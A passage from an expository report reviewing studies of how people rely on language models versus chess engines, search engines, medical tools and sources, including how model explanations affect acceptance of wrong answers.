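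Other comparisons are just as mixed. One of the *Nature Medicine* reviewers pointed to a safety benchmark called NOHARM, on which a medical model narrowly beat the best general-purpose one. The evidence from 2026 doesn't show that either type of system is reliably more accurate on questions answered in words. So we can't conclude that a physician made an error just because they followed Gemini when OpenEvidence disagreed.

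### Chess engines

Chess is a much clearer case. An engine such as Stockfish searches possible continuations and returns a move, the expected sequence of play, and an evaluation in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), but no explanation of why the move is good. A language model asked about the same position names a move and gives reasons in ordinary chess language.

In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) tested both the models' moves and their reasons for them in October 2026. They estimated playing strength from 32 games against engines. They also gave each model 1,000 positions from human games and used Stockfish to check the move it recommended and the line of play it predicted. A move counted as a mistake if it reduced the player's expected win rate by at least 10 percentage points compared with Stockfish's choice. By the chess site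 Lichess's conversion, that is like going from an equal position to being about 1.1 pawns behind.

| System | Estimated rating | First move sound | Whole line sound | Fluency (1–5) | Conceptual coherence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 97.1% | 66.6% | 4.45 | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 89.0% | 63.0% | 4.98 | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 86.8% | 61.5% | 4.99 | 3.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 73.6% | 47.1% | 4.96 | 2.94 |
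| C1-4B | Lost every game | 38.8% | – | 4.94 | 2.16 |

QUEEN is the researchers' own system, which joins a small language model to a chess network, and C1-4B is an earlier language model trained for chess. The median grandmaster has a rating of 2730 on the same scale. Ratings can be converted into expected results:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) ÷ 400))

Gemini would score about 4.5 points in 100 games against a median grandmaster, counting draws as half a point. The best engines are stronger than any grandmaster. Someone who played Gemini's recommendation in 40 typical positions would make about four mistakes. When a chess engine and the language model disagree, following the language model is nearly always a mistake.

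Even so, language models have improved quickly. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) rated OpenAI's o3, on its low reasoning setting, at about 758 in December 2025, and most of the models tested could not consistently beat an opponent that moved at random. The two papers use different rating scales, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but the improvement is far too large for the difference in scales to explain.

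The fluency column shows why a reader would struggle to notice the difference in strength. C1-4B lost all 32 games and chose a sound move in under 40% of positions, yet it scored nearly as high for fluency as the best general-purpose models. QUEEN was by far the strongest player and the least fluent. The conceptual coherence score, which measures whether an explanation uses chess ideas properly and avoids inventing things, separates the systems better, but it still ranks GPT-5.6 Sol above Gemini and QUEEN, which are both stronger players. Sol assigned all of these scores, including its own, so small differences mean little.

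The reasons were also less reliable than the moves. Gemini's first move was sound in 89% of positions, but the whole line was sound in only 63%. So in about a quarter of positions, it recommended a good move but supported it with a line that contained a mistake. Players might reject the good move after finding the mistake, or accept the line and learn something false.

Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested whether explanations contain anything specific to the moves they are meant to justify. The test deleted every mention of the move from an explanation and asked a model to work out the move from the remaining text. The main tests used explanations by GPT-4.1-mini, an older and much weaker model, for 200 endgame puzzles. When GPT-4.1-mini also did the guessing, it recovered the move it had originally chosen in 38–40% of cases, and the correct move in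 only 6–9%. The 38–40% figure may overstate how much the explanations reveal, because the same model might pick the same move again without them.

Parfenova's control test on 50 of the puzzles supports that suspicion. Llama-3.3-70B, a model from a different company, guessed GPT-4.1-mini's move 4.7% of the time from the board alone, 7.3% with the edited explanation, and 68% with the original. Nearly all of the useful information was in the name of the move. The rest of the text used chess language but would have fit many other moves about as well.

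The right vocabulary was also not a sign that a move was correct. In rook endings, GPT-4.1-mini found the solution 9.2% of the time when it mentioned an expected theme, such as rook activity, and 14.3% of the time when it didn't. Newer models play far better, so their explanations may be more closely tied to their moves.

Tide tables and legal databases also have an advantage over general-purpose language models, but it comes from calculation or accurate records rather than skill. In all these cases, a language model can use the tool itself, and then only has to report the result correctly.

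### Predictors trained on one kind of data

Search is only part of a chess engine's advantage, since a chess program can do very well without it. Leela Chess Zero's network takes in the 64 squares of the board and returns probabilities for each legal move and for a win, draw or loss. Bhaskar and colleagues describe the version they used as near-superhuman even without search. It has 240 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, which makes it tiny compared with general-purpose language models. In this case, training on a single kind of data produced a better predictor than training on almost every kind.

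Medical imaging offers a similar but less decisive example. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3 models, outperformed substantially larger general-purpose models on medical image tasks. Its smallest version cost 500 times less to run than the most expensive model in the comparison. However, MedGemma also writes text, so it isn't a pure predictor like mammography software, and one medical model's results don't show that every imaging product outperforms general-purpose models.

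Specialisation seems to help less with text than with scans. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most medical language models did no better than several general-purpose ones, and only one of them, the 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, often came second. The medical models also differed from the others in age and size, so the result doesn't show that medical training is useless. Specialisation may help less with text because general-purpose models have already been trained on a great deal of medical writing but relatively few scans.

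Researchers should also compare a risk calculator with a language model by giving both the records of patients whose outcomes are already known, getting a probability from each, and measuring calibration and discrimination as described in the previous section. Clinicians' ratings would be a poor substitute, because a language model could write a clear and medically sensible account of every patient's risk while giving nearly all of them the same 20%. A physician reading one account at a time would have no way to notice that the estimates barely varied.

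## What people do when they can use either

Most experiments that compare a language model with another source randomly assign each participant to one or the other, so participants don't choose between them. In a few experiments, people can consult both. None of those described here offered a choice between a general-purpose model and a tool known to be more accurate, such as a chess engine, so they provide only indirect evidence about deference. Most also used models from 2023 or 2024, so their error rates are out of date.

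### Checking claims against Wikipedia

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true. Other crowdworkers had written the claims to fool readers. Each of five groups had 16 participants, and each participant judged 20 claims, half of them false. The first group saw only the claim. The second also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked most relevant, and the third instead saw a short explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from those paragraphs. The fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. The fifth saw two GPT-3.5 explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

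The table splits the claims by whether GPT-3.5's single explanation reached the right verdict, including for the groups that never saw it.

| What participants saw | Correct when GPT-3.5 was right | Correct when GPT-3.5 was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
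| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | – |

Overall, people shown the explanation were right 74% of the time, compared with 73% for those shown the paragraphs and 59% for those shown only the claim. People with the explanation also took well under half as long as those with the paragraphs. But when the explanation was wrong, its readers did worse than people who had no help. Many said it looked convincing, especially where it quoted Wikipedia, or that they knew nothing about the subject and so trusted ChatGPT.

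These people may have been right to read the explanation instead of the paragraphs. GPT-3.5 was right on 78% of the claims, so someone who agreed with it every time would have beaten the average reader of the paragraphs. Compared with the paragraphs, the explanation raised readers' accuracy by 8 points when it was right and lowered it by 19 when it was wrong. By the break-even formula given earlier, reading the explanation is better if the model is right more than about 70% of the time (19 ÷ 27). Without the Wikipedia paragraphs to work from, GPT-3.5 was right on only 59.5% of the claims. At that rate, its readers would have been about 3 points less accurate than readers of the paragraphs, assuming they trusted it just as much. These figures are rough because each group had only 16 people.

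Participants who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. One explanation stated that a claim about the burial of the judge Charles Evans Hughes was false, then listed facts that supported the claim. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would reduce errors overall but make the remaining ones harder to notice.

Adding the paragraphs to the explanation raised accuracy on the misleading claims from 35% to 43%, which was not a significant change, and eliminated the time savings. People who had only the paragraphs scored 54% on those claims.

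The two-sided explanations reduced over-reliance, raising accuracy on the misleading claims to 56%. But they cut accuracy from 87% to 73% on the claims that GPT-3.5 had got right, because participants had to decide which side to believe and the wrong side could be persuasive. For example, one false claim put Joe Torre third in baseball history for wins as a manager. The explanation against it correctly placed him fifth, while the one in favour just repeated that he was third. Since GPT-3.5 was right much more often than it was wrong, two-sided explanations would give an overall accuracy of about 69%, lower than either the single explanation or the paragraphs.

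### Choosing a car

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), 90 people played the owner of a delivery business and made five choices, each between two SUVs. The better SUV was the one with more cargo space for its length, so each choice had a correct answer. Some participants used a search engine that returned links, and 51 used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences.

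On the first four choices, the groups were about equally accurate, at 92% with the search engine and 95% with the model. The researchers had picked the fifth because GPT-3.5 tended to get it wrong, often giving the 2020 Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of down. On this choice, 93% of the search group were right, compared with 47% of the model group. Across all five, people averaged 3.4 minutes per choice with the search engine and 1.6 minutes with the model.

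The search logs show that, on the fifth choice, 30 people in the model group asked only one question. Of these, 23 received a wrong answer and chose the wrong vehicle, while the other seven received a right answer and chose the right one. Most of the 23 had pasted the instructions into the tool, whereas the seven had put the question in their own words. The later version of the paper, *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), explains that the researchers had set the tool to return the same response to the same text. Pasting the instructions therefore all but determined the answer a person received. Nobody in the model group who received a wrong measurement asked about it again, even though the cargo space given for the 4Runner was oddly small for such a large vehicle.

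A second experiment, with 120 people and the older GPT-3, tested whether a warning would help. The tool marked a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. On the choice designed to mislead, accuracy was 26% without highlighting, 53% with red highlighting, and 58% when the tool also marked the more probable measurements in green. The improvement came mostly from people who asked a further question. However, the researchers had supplied the model with the correct measurements for every question on that choice except the first, so asking again was an unusually good way to get them.

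Other comparisons found a similar pattern for ordinary tasks. *How generative AI is transforming consumer decision making*, from the German market research institute NIM, describes a study in which 1,503 Americans chose between three smartphones or three theme parks. The researchers assigned them either ChatGPT or Google as their main tool and let them visit other websites. According to the summary in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), ChatGPT users visited fewer sites than Google users and were no less accurate. The same paper also describes a comparison of Bing Chat with Bing's ordinary search across 24 tasks. People performed equally well with both but felt more successful with the chatbot.

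### Answers of similar quality

Giving people equally accurate answers from two sources is a more direct way to test whether they trust a language model too much. In January 2024, researchers asked 199 people in the United States three obscure questions, such as who wrote the *Codex Seraphinianus*. Each question came with an answer attributed to an "AI-assistant". Half of the participants saw answers written by ChatGPT, and the rest saw featured snippets, the short website extracts that Google displays above its search results. To make a wrong snippet, the researchers copied ChatGPT's error into it. Participants won five cents for a right answer, lost five for a wrong one, and could decline to answer.

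People didn't trust ChatGPT's text significantly more than the snippets, or follow it more often. On a seven-point scale, average trust after the first question was 5.04 for ChatGPT and 4.99 for the snippets. By the end, after participants had learned of the assistant's mistakes, it had fallen to 3.39 and 3.53. This is evidence against the idea that a language model's writing style is especially persuasive. But the snippets were also fluent, confident paragraphs, and participants didn't know which system had supplied the answer. The experiment didn't test how people would treat a chart or a bare score.

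*Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024, revised 2026) reports an Osaka University study of the reverse combination, a named source with no prose. Students saw 30 Japanese news articles. Some were written entirely by humans, some by GPT-2, an early language model, and some began with human text that GPT-2 continued. Students estimated what percentage of each article a human had written, saw an estimate from ChatGPT or a fellow student, and then gave a final answer.

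On average, students moved their estimates 59% of the way towards ChatGPT's, but only 33% of the way towards another student's. ChatGPT's estimates were hardly any better, scoring 72.1% compared with 71.9% for the students', on a scale where 100% means no error and always answering "50" would score 60.3%. Explanations and fluency can't have caused the difference in reliance, because the researchers had told ChatGPT to reply with only a number. The students' existing beliefs about ChatGPT are a more likely cause.

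In further sessions in 2025, some students received estimates from linguists instead and moved 55% of the way towards them, while others moved 50% of the way towards ChatGPT's. The linguists' estimates scored only 69.2%, so the students gave somewhat more weight to the specialists even though they were less accurate than ChatGPT. Fu and Hanaki advise against judging the linguists' skill by this score, because the linguists, unlike the students, had no financial incentive to be accurate. ChatGPT received more weight in the 2023 and 2024 sessions than the linguists did in 2025, and Fu and Hanaki suspect that people's beliefs about AI detection changed in between. Nobody in the study could consult software built to detect machine-written text, the obvious specialised tool for the task.

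### Medical advice for the public

A much larger experiment found that people can do worse with a language model than with their usual methods, even when the model is very accurate. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Each read one or two descriptions of a medical problem as if it had happened at home. They then chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had drawn up the lists of relevant conditions.

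The researchers assigned participants either to one of three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using those models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these users but was significantly more likely to name a relevant condition. Its odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high, which still implies a rate below 50%.

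Some of the models' accuracy disappeared during the conversation:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those participants mentioned further symptoms later. Some asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to suggest. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

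The larger loss came between the conversation and the final answer. A relevant condition came up in roughly two-thirds of the conversations but in only about a third of the final answers. Models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant, while participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant. Participants were therefore only slightly better at recognising relevant conditions than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

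Many of these people had a correct suggestion on the screen and left it out of their answer, so too much trust in the models doesn't fully explain the result. The researchers required them to use a chatbot, so the result also doesn't show that they would have chosen one over a search engine. But it does matter when judging which source is more accurate. A model that is right 95% of the time when it has all the facts may be a worse choice for a patient than a search engine if the patient doesn't know which facts to give it or which of its suggestions to believe.

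Newer models might ask better questions and offer fewer wrong suggestions, but high test scores alone wouldn't show this. Bean and colleagues also tested the models on questions about the same conditions from MedQA, the exam-style test used to compare clinical products with general-purpose models. Even when a model scored above 80% on these questions, its users sometimes scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers then replaced the human participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients did better than the human participants, and the two groups' results were only weakly related.

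### When both are available

Outside the laboratory, people can switch between sources. Yazan and colleagues point out that chatbots now search the web before answering, and that most search engines display an AI summary with their results. Their experiment is closer to this situation. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a GPT-4.1 chatbot already on the screen and a button that opened a Google search. Participants could also visit any other site or chatbot, and a browser extension recorded where they went. The researchers deliberately made the chatbot's answer wrong on three questions.

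Eighty-two participants visited a source other than an AI system on every question, and 63 never visited one. Whether people checked depended more on the person than on the question. Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check, but they rated their trust after the task, so some may have adjusted the rating to fit what they had just done. Participants were more likely to visit an ordinary website when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but no more likely to do so when its answer was wrong.

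Checking websites didn't make people more accurate either, though visits to other AI systems were associated with higher accuracy. The researchers had chosen questions on which websites disagree or mislead, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil, and had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common mistakes in the search results. On these questions, participants who stayed with the chatbot instead of searching therefore weren't neglecting a clearly more accurate tool.

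The conditions may also have encouraged checking. Participants knew that software was recording the sites they visited, and every question came with a button labelled "Web Search". The 41% who checked every time may be a larger share than among people at home, but it is large enough to show that not everyone accepts a chatbot's answer on sight.

Yazan and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on medical questions in which all participants could consult other sources and some also had an AI system. Those with the AI system checked less and were less accurate overall than those without it. As in the study by Bean and colleagues, having a chatbot available seems to have made people less likely to use sources that could have given them better answers.

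### Saving effort

People may choose a language model because it is quicker, even if they don't believe it is more accurate. The ratings in the car experiment fit this explanation. Participants scored their experience with the model at 4.41 out of 5 and with the search engine at 3.10, but they rated the two as equally reliable.

The time saved has to be weighed against the errors. Using the slower source is worthwhile if:

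value of a right answer × gain in accuracy > value of the extra time

On the 4Runner comparison, the search group was 46 points more accurate than the group using GPT-3.5. If a model did that badly on one car comparison in ten and matched the search engine on the rest, always using the search engine would raise accuracy by 4.6 points and take 1.8 minutes longer each time. At £15 an hour, that time is worth 45p, so the search engine is the better choice only if a right answer is worth more than about £10 (0.45 ÷ 0.046). The extra time is therefore worthwhile for someone buying a car, but not for someone settling an argument about cars.

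The participants had even less reason to take the extra time, because they received a flat $4 however long they took, with no bonus for accuracy. Real buyers may therefore accept the first answer less readily than the participants did. But paying for accuracy doesn't necessarily make people check. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants could earn an extra 10p per question, and nearly a third still never opened an ordinary website.

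Effort also matters after someone has chosen a source. The ten Wikipedia paragraphs in the fact-checking experiment came to almost 1,900 words, and people spent two and a half minutes on each claim, so they must have skimmed. Reading every word would have improved their chances of catching an error, but few people would read that much to check a single fact.

Saving effort can't be the whole explanation, though, because people can't sensibly trade accuracy for time unless they know roughly how often the quicker source is wrong. More than half of the model group in the car experiment received a wrong answer on the fifth choice, yet they rated their tool's reliability as highly as the search group rated theirs. They had good reason to like the model's speed, but they didn't know how much accuracy they had lost by using it. At Sully Island, using a chatbot saved only the minute or so it takes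 to find a tide table, and a wrong answer could leave a walker cut off by the sea. A walker who knew how often chatbots got tide times wrong would hardly have risked that to save a minute.

An experiment could separate the two motives by removing the difference in effort. It could show equally short answers from a chatbot and a specialised tool on the same screen, and record which one people follow when the two disagree. Some participants would also see how often each source had been right. If they still followed the chatbot when its record was worse, the reason could not be that it saved them time or that they didn't know it was less accurate.

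## How explanations make wrong answers more acceptable

Users who don't know how often a chatbot is wrong have to judge each answer by what is on the screen, which is mostly the reasons given for it. Suppose someone with no population figures to hand asks whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They can't check the answer, but they can judge whether the reasons make sense and fit together, and if the reasons do, the answer starts to look right.

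This is good evidence only if wrong answers come with coherent reasons less often than right ones do. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds of being right after reading = odds before reading × (share of right answers with coherent reasons ÷ share of wrong answers with coherent reasons)

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT defend both the right and the wrong answer to 12 factual questions. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted itself, and only three of those for wrong answers did. Consistent explanations were therefore 1.33 times as common for right answers as for wrong ones. A reader who thought an answer had a 50% chance of being right should have raised that to only 57% after finding no contradiction in its explanation. Twelve questions are too few for a precise figure, and ChatGPT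 might have contradicted itself more or less often when defending answers it had chosen. But if a model can write a consistent explanation for most wrong answers, consistency is only weak evidence that an answer is right.

Some explanations also contain something the reader can test. In one of Kim and colleagues' sessions, a participant asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the first square held one grain and the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. The participant accepted its answer at first, but found the error after checking some sources. ChatGPT's explanation gave the participant a way to verify the answer, because looking up the size of a Go board is much easier than working out the whole problem. An explanation that only argues for an answer gives the reader nothing to check in this way. Whether a reader can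 test an explanation also depends partly on their expertise. A strong chess player can play through the line a language model gives to support a move and find the mistake in it, whereas a beginner has to take it on trust.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT in June 2024. Each person answered three questions while thinking aloud and could send as many messages as they liked. ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13, and they ended up agreeing with it in nine. Their average confidence in those nine wrong answers was 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 for the right answers they accepted.

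The participants then tried the questions again with suggested prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in only eight. One reason they gave for the rise was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer. Sources were more useful. Participants reached the right answer despite a wrong one from ChatGPT 11 times, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources.

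The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people in the United States. Each person answered eight factual questions, choosing between two options, with help from "Theta", which the researchers described as a prototype similar to ChatGPT. They had prepared Theta's responses in advance and made half of them wrong. A response could include a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. Participants never learned which answers were right.

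| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer usually seemed more likely. This is why people agreed with bare answers more often when those answers were wrong. The useful comparisons are therefore between rows.

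Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about 5, but that difference depends on the three explanations that contradicted themselves. One included both the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and population figures of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Across responses with and without sources, people agreed with wrong answers 73% of the time without an explanation, 83% with a consistent one and 70% with a self-contradictory one. For right answers, explanations raised agreement from 70% to 79%. A consistent explanation therefore raised agreement about as much for a wrong answer as for a right one. By the break-even formula given earlier, consistent explanations would still raise users' accuracy if the model is right more than about 54% of the time.

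The contradictions arose by accident and on only three questions, so something else about those questions may have made people more doubtful. Despite the contradictions, most people still agreed with Theta across the three questions, although anyone who divided 213 by 430 would have seen that the answer on Brazil was wrong.

Without sources, participants rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost equally, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7. Explanations also made them less curious. After a bare wrong answer, 65% wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation. As in the car-buying experiment, people who have stopped asking questions are unlikely to discover an error.

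Adding sources to a bare answer raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Explanations did not have this effect. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong and supplied sources, people who opened at least one were right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who opened none and about 20% when no sources were supplied. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, so the links may have helped less than these figures suggest.

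The links in this experiment were also unusually good, as the researchers found that all of them were real and relevant and that they tended to be accurate. Some participants said that merely seeing sources made an answer more credible. That would be a poor reason to believe an answer with invented citations, like those ChatGPT gave Steven Schwartz. When Theta gave an explanation as well as sources, participants agreed with its wrong answers 77% of the time, almost as often as when it gave only the answer.

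### Reasoning traces and arguments for both sides

Palod and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation on their engineering exam problems. One group of participants saw a reasoning trace, the working that a model writes out before it answers. Another saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what most commercial chatbots display. A third group saw an argument for the answer that a second model had written afterwards, and a fourth saw two arguments, one for the answer and one against it. Each group had 25 people, and another 25 saw no explanation.

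| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In the paper's figures, only the argument written after the answer made wrong answers more acceptable, by about 4 points. Reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that traces, like arguments written afterwards, persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right. Each percentage is based on roughly 100 judgements, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points, so even the 7-point fall for two-sided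 arguments could be due to chance. If the measured differences are real, every kind of explanation made people somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The results fit the mechanism better for problems that participants said they could not solve. On these, people who read an argument written afterwards judged 51.2% of answers correctly, about the same as guessing. People who read the trace judged 58.9% correctly, and those who read both sides 56.7%. A raw trace may include false starts and doubts that a finished argument leaves out, which would give readers more evidence for judging the answer, but the study didn't test this.

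Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the arguments written afterwards by a model that had played no part in finding the answer, but for only 56.5% of the traces produced by the answering model itself. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Feeling that they had understood an answer was therefore a poor sign that it was right. Part of the link between helpfulness and acceptance may run in the other direction, because people who have already decided to accept an answer may rate its explanation more kindly.

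### Making the argument stronger

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested with 320 people whether more persuasive explanations make an answer more acceptable. Participants read a table of facts about a person and predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned above a certain amount. GPT-4o's prediction appeared with the table. A quarter of the participants saw the prediction alone, and the others also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked GPT-4o to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. After each of 20 decisions, participants learned whether they had been right.

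Only the neutral explanation significantly increased how often people followed the prediction. The researchers had expected people to follow it more often as the explanation became more persuasive, but the extremely persuasive explanation, which used exaggerated and manipulative language, had less effect than the neutral one and made people take longer to decide.

None of the explanations significantly changed people's accuracy. GPT-4o was right roughly 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the instructions, so following it more often should have helped if people had done so when it was right. An additional analysis suggests it didn't help because much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions. That analysis was unplanned, so it needs repeating.

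These explanations could not have let anyone verify a prediction, because a student's age, absences and parents' education don't settle whether the student passed. They could only restate facts from the table as support for the prediction. Yet a plainly worded explanation was enough to make people follow GPT-4o more often. A neutral tone therefore doesn't make an explanation harmless, and readers who are wary of salesmanship may not notice its influence.

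### Readers with opinions of their own

So far, the participants have mostly lacked the knowledge to answer the questions themselves. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) used questions that need only common sense, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. For each of 100 questions, GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against both the correct answer and a wrong one. People then rated how plausible an answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table gives average ratings over the study's two sets of 50 questions.

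| Argument shown | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| For the answer | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Against the answer | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

Reading an argument for an answer led people to rate wrong answers nearly half a point more plausible, but correct answers less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that people don't expect anyone to argue for something obvious, so an argument for it makes them wonder whether it is true. Whichever arguments people read, their ratings of correct and wrong answers were closer together than with no argument.

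The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so a change of raters could explain some of the differences from the first row, but not why arguments for and against the same answer had such different effects. Raters could also find a wrong answer more plausible without accepting it. Correct answers kept the higher average throughout, and nobody had to choose between a correct answer and a wrong one.

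Two-sided arguments may help people who know very little about a question, but may only make those who would have been right anyway less sure. Here the arguments lowered the ratings of correct answers by 0.7 points and hardly changed those of wrong ones. Palod and colleagues found a similar drop among participants who said they knew the answer to a problem at once. They judged 80.0% of answers correctly with no explanation and 61.5% with arguments for both sides, although there can't have been many of them, given how hard the problems were. Among those who couldn't solve the problem, two-sided arguments raised accuracy from 46.7% to 56.7%. Such arguments also helped people in the Wikipedia fact-checking experiment, compared with seeing the claim alone.

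Knowing something about a subject can also make people ignore an AI's reasons. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked 80 people whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last. Participants read the lyrics, heard 20 seconds of each song and gave their own answers. They then saw predictions from a supposed AI, which the researchers had set to be right half the time. Half of the participants also saw a bogus explanation for each prediction, which ChatGPT wrote as though a randomly chosen line of the lyrics had determined the prediction.

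People rarely switched to the AI's answer, doing so in an average of 8% of disagreements whether or not they saw explanations. Seven people with explanations switched at least once, compared with ten without. Those with explanations reported slightly more trust, with a median of −0.22 compared with −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2, but only 31 people filled in that questionnaire. According to the paper, explanations raised people's stated trust while making them less willing to follow the AI. But it found no statistically significant differences, so this mismatch could easily be chance.

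The explanations didn't win many people over, even though most participants who commented on them found them plausible. Participants had heard the music, while the AI supposedly knew only the lyrics, the singer and the country. Their own answers were right about two-thirds of the time, so they did well to keep them. But they didn't notice the flaws in the explanations. Some explanations praised the singer's delivery, which the AI could not have heard, and nobody remarked on it. Having to answer first may also have made people reluctant to switch.

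### Choosing an adviser by its reasons

People might also prefer one adviser to another because they like its reasons. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people to choose among three AI advisers on everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. The researchers used participants' earlier answers to a questionnaire about their values to work out which option those values favoured.

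For someone who valued caring for others above achievement, the favoured option was going to the party. One adviser recommended going to show the friend that they cared. Another recommended going because it would be good for their reputation. The third recommended staying at home to work, arguing that caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself. Across the dilemmas, participants chose the adviser that matched both their values and the favoured option 31% of the time, the one that matched only the option 29% of the time, and the one that matched only their values 40% of the time.

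The paper interprets this as a preference for advisers that share people's reasons but not their decision. A simpler explanation is that two of the advisers recommended the same option, so they split the choices of everyone who agreed with it. Together they received 60%. Only one adviser recommended staying at home, so anyone who wanted to do that had to choose it, whatever they thought of its reasons. Many participants could have been in this position, since the researchers inferred the favoured option from a questionnaire instead of asking participants which one they preferred.

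Comparing the two advisers that recommended the same option is a cleaner test, because only their reasons differed. The gap between them was 1.9 points and not statistically significant. The researchers also wrote replies that recommended the other option for the other reason, such as staying at home for the sake of one's career, but did not show them, so the study did not test whether reasons mattered on that side of the dilemma. Overall, it provides little evidence that people pick an adviser for its reasons. It also does not address over-reliance, because the dilemmas had no correct answers.

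### Whether the user can check

Explanations should do the least harm when users are experts and have the evidence in front of them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description of the patient and at least one scan. Some worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis.

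| GPT-4's advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

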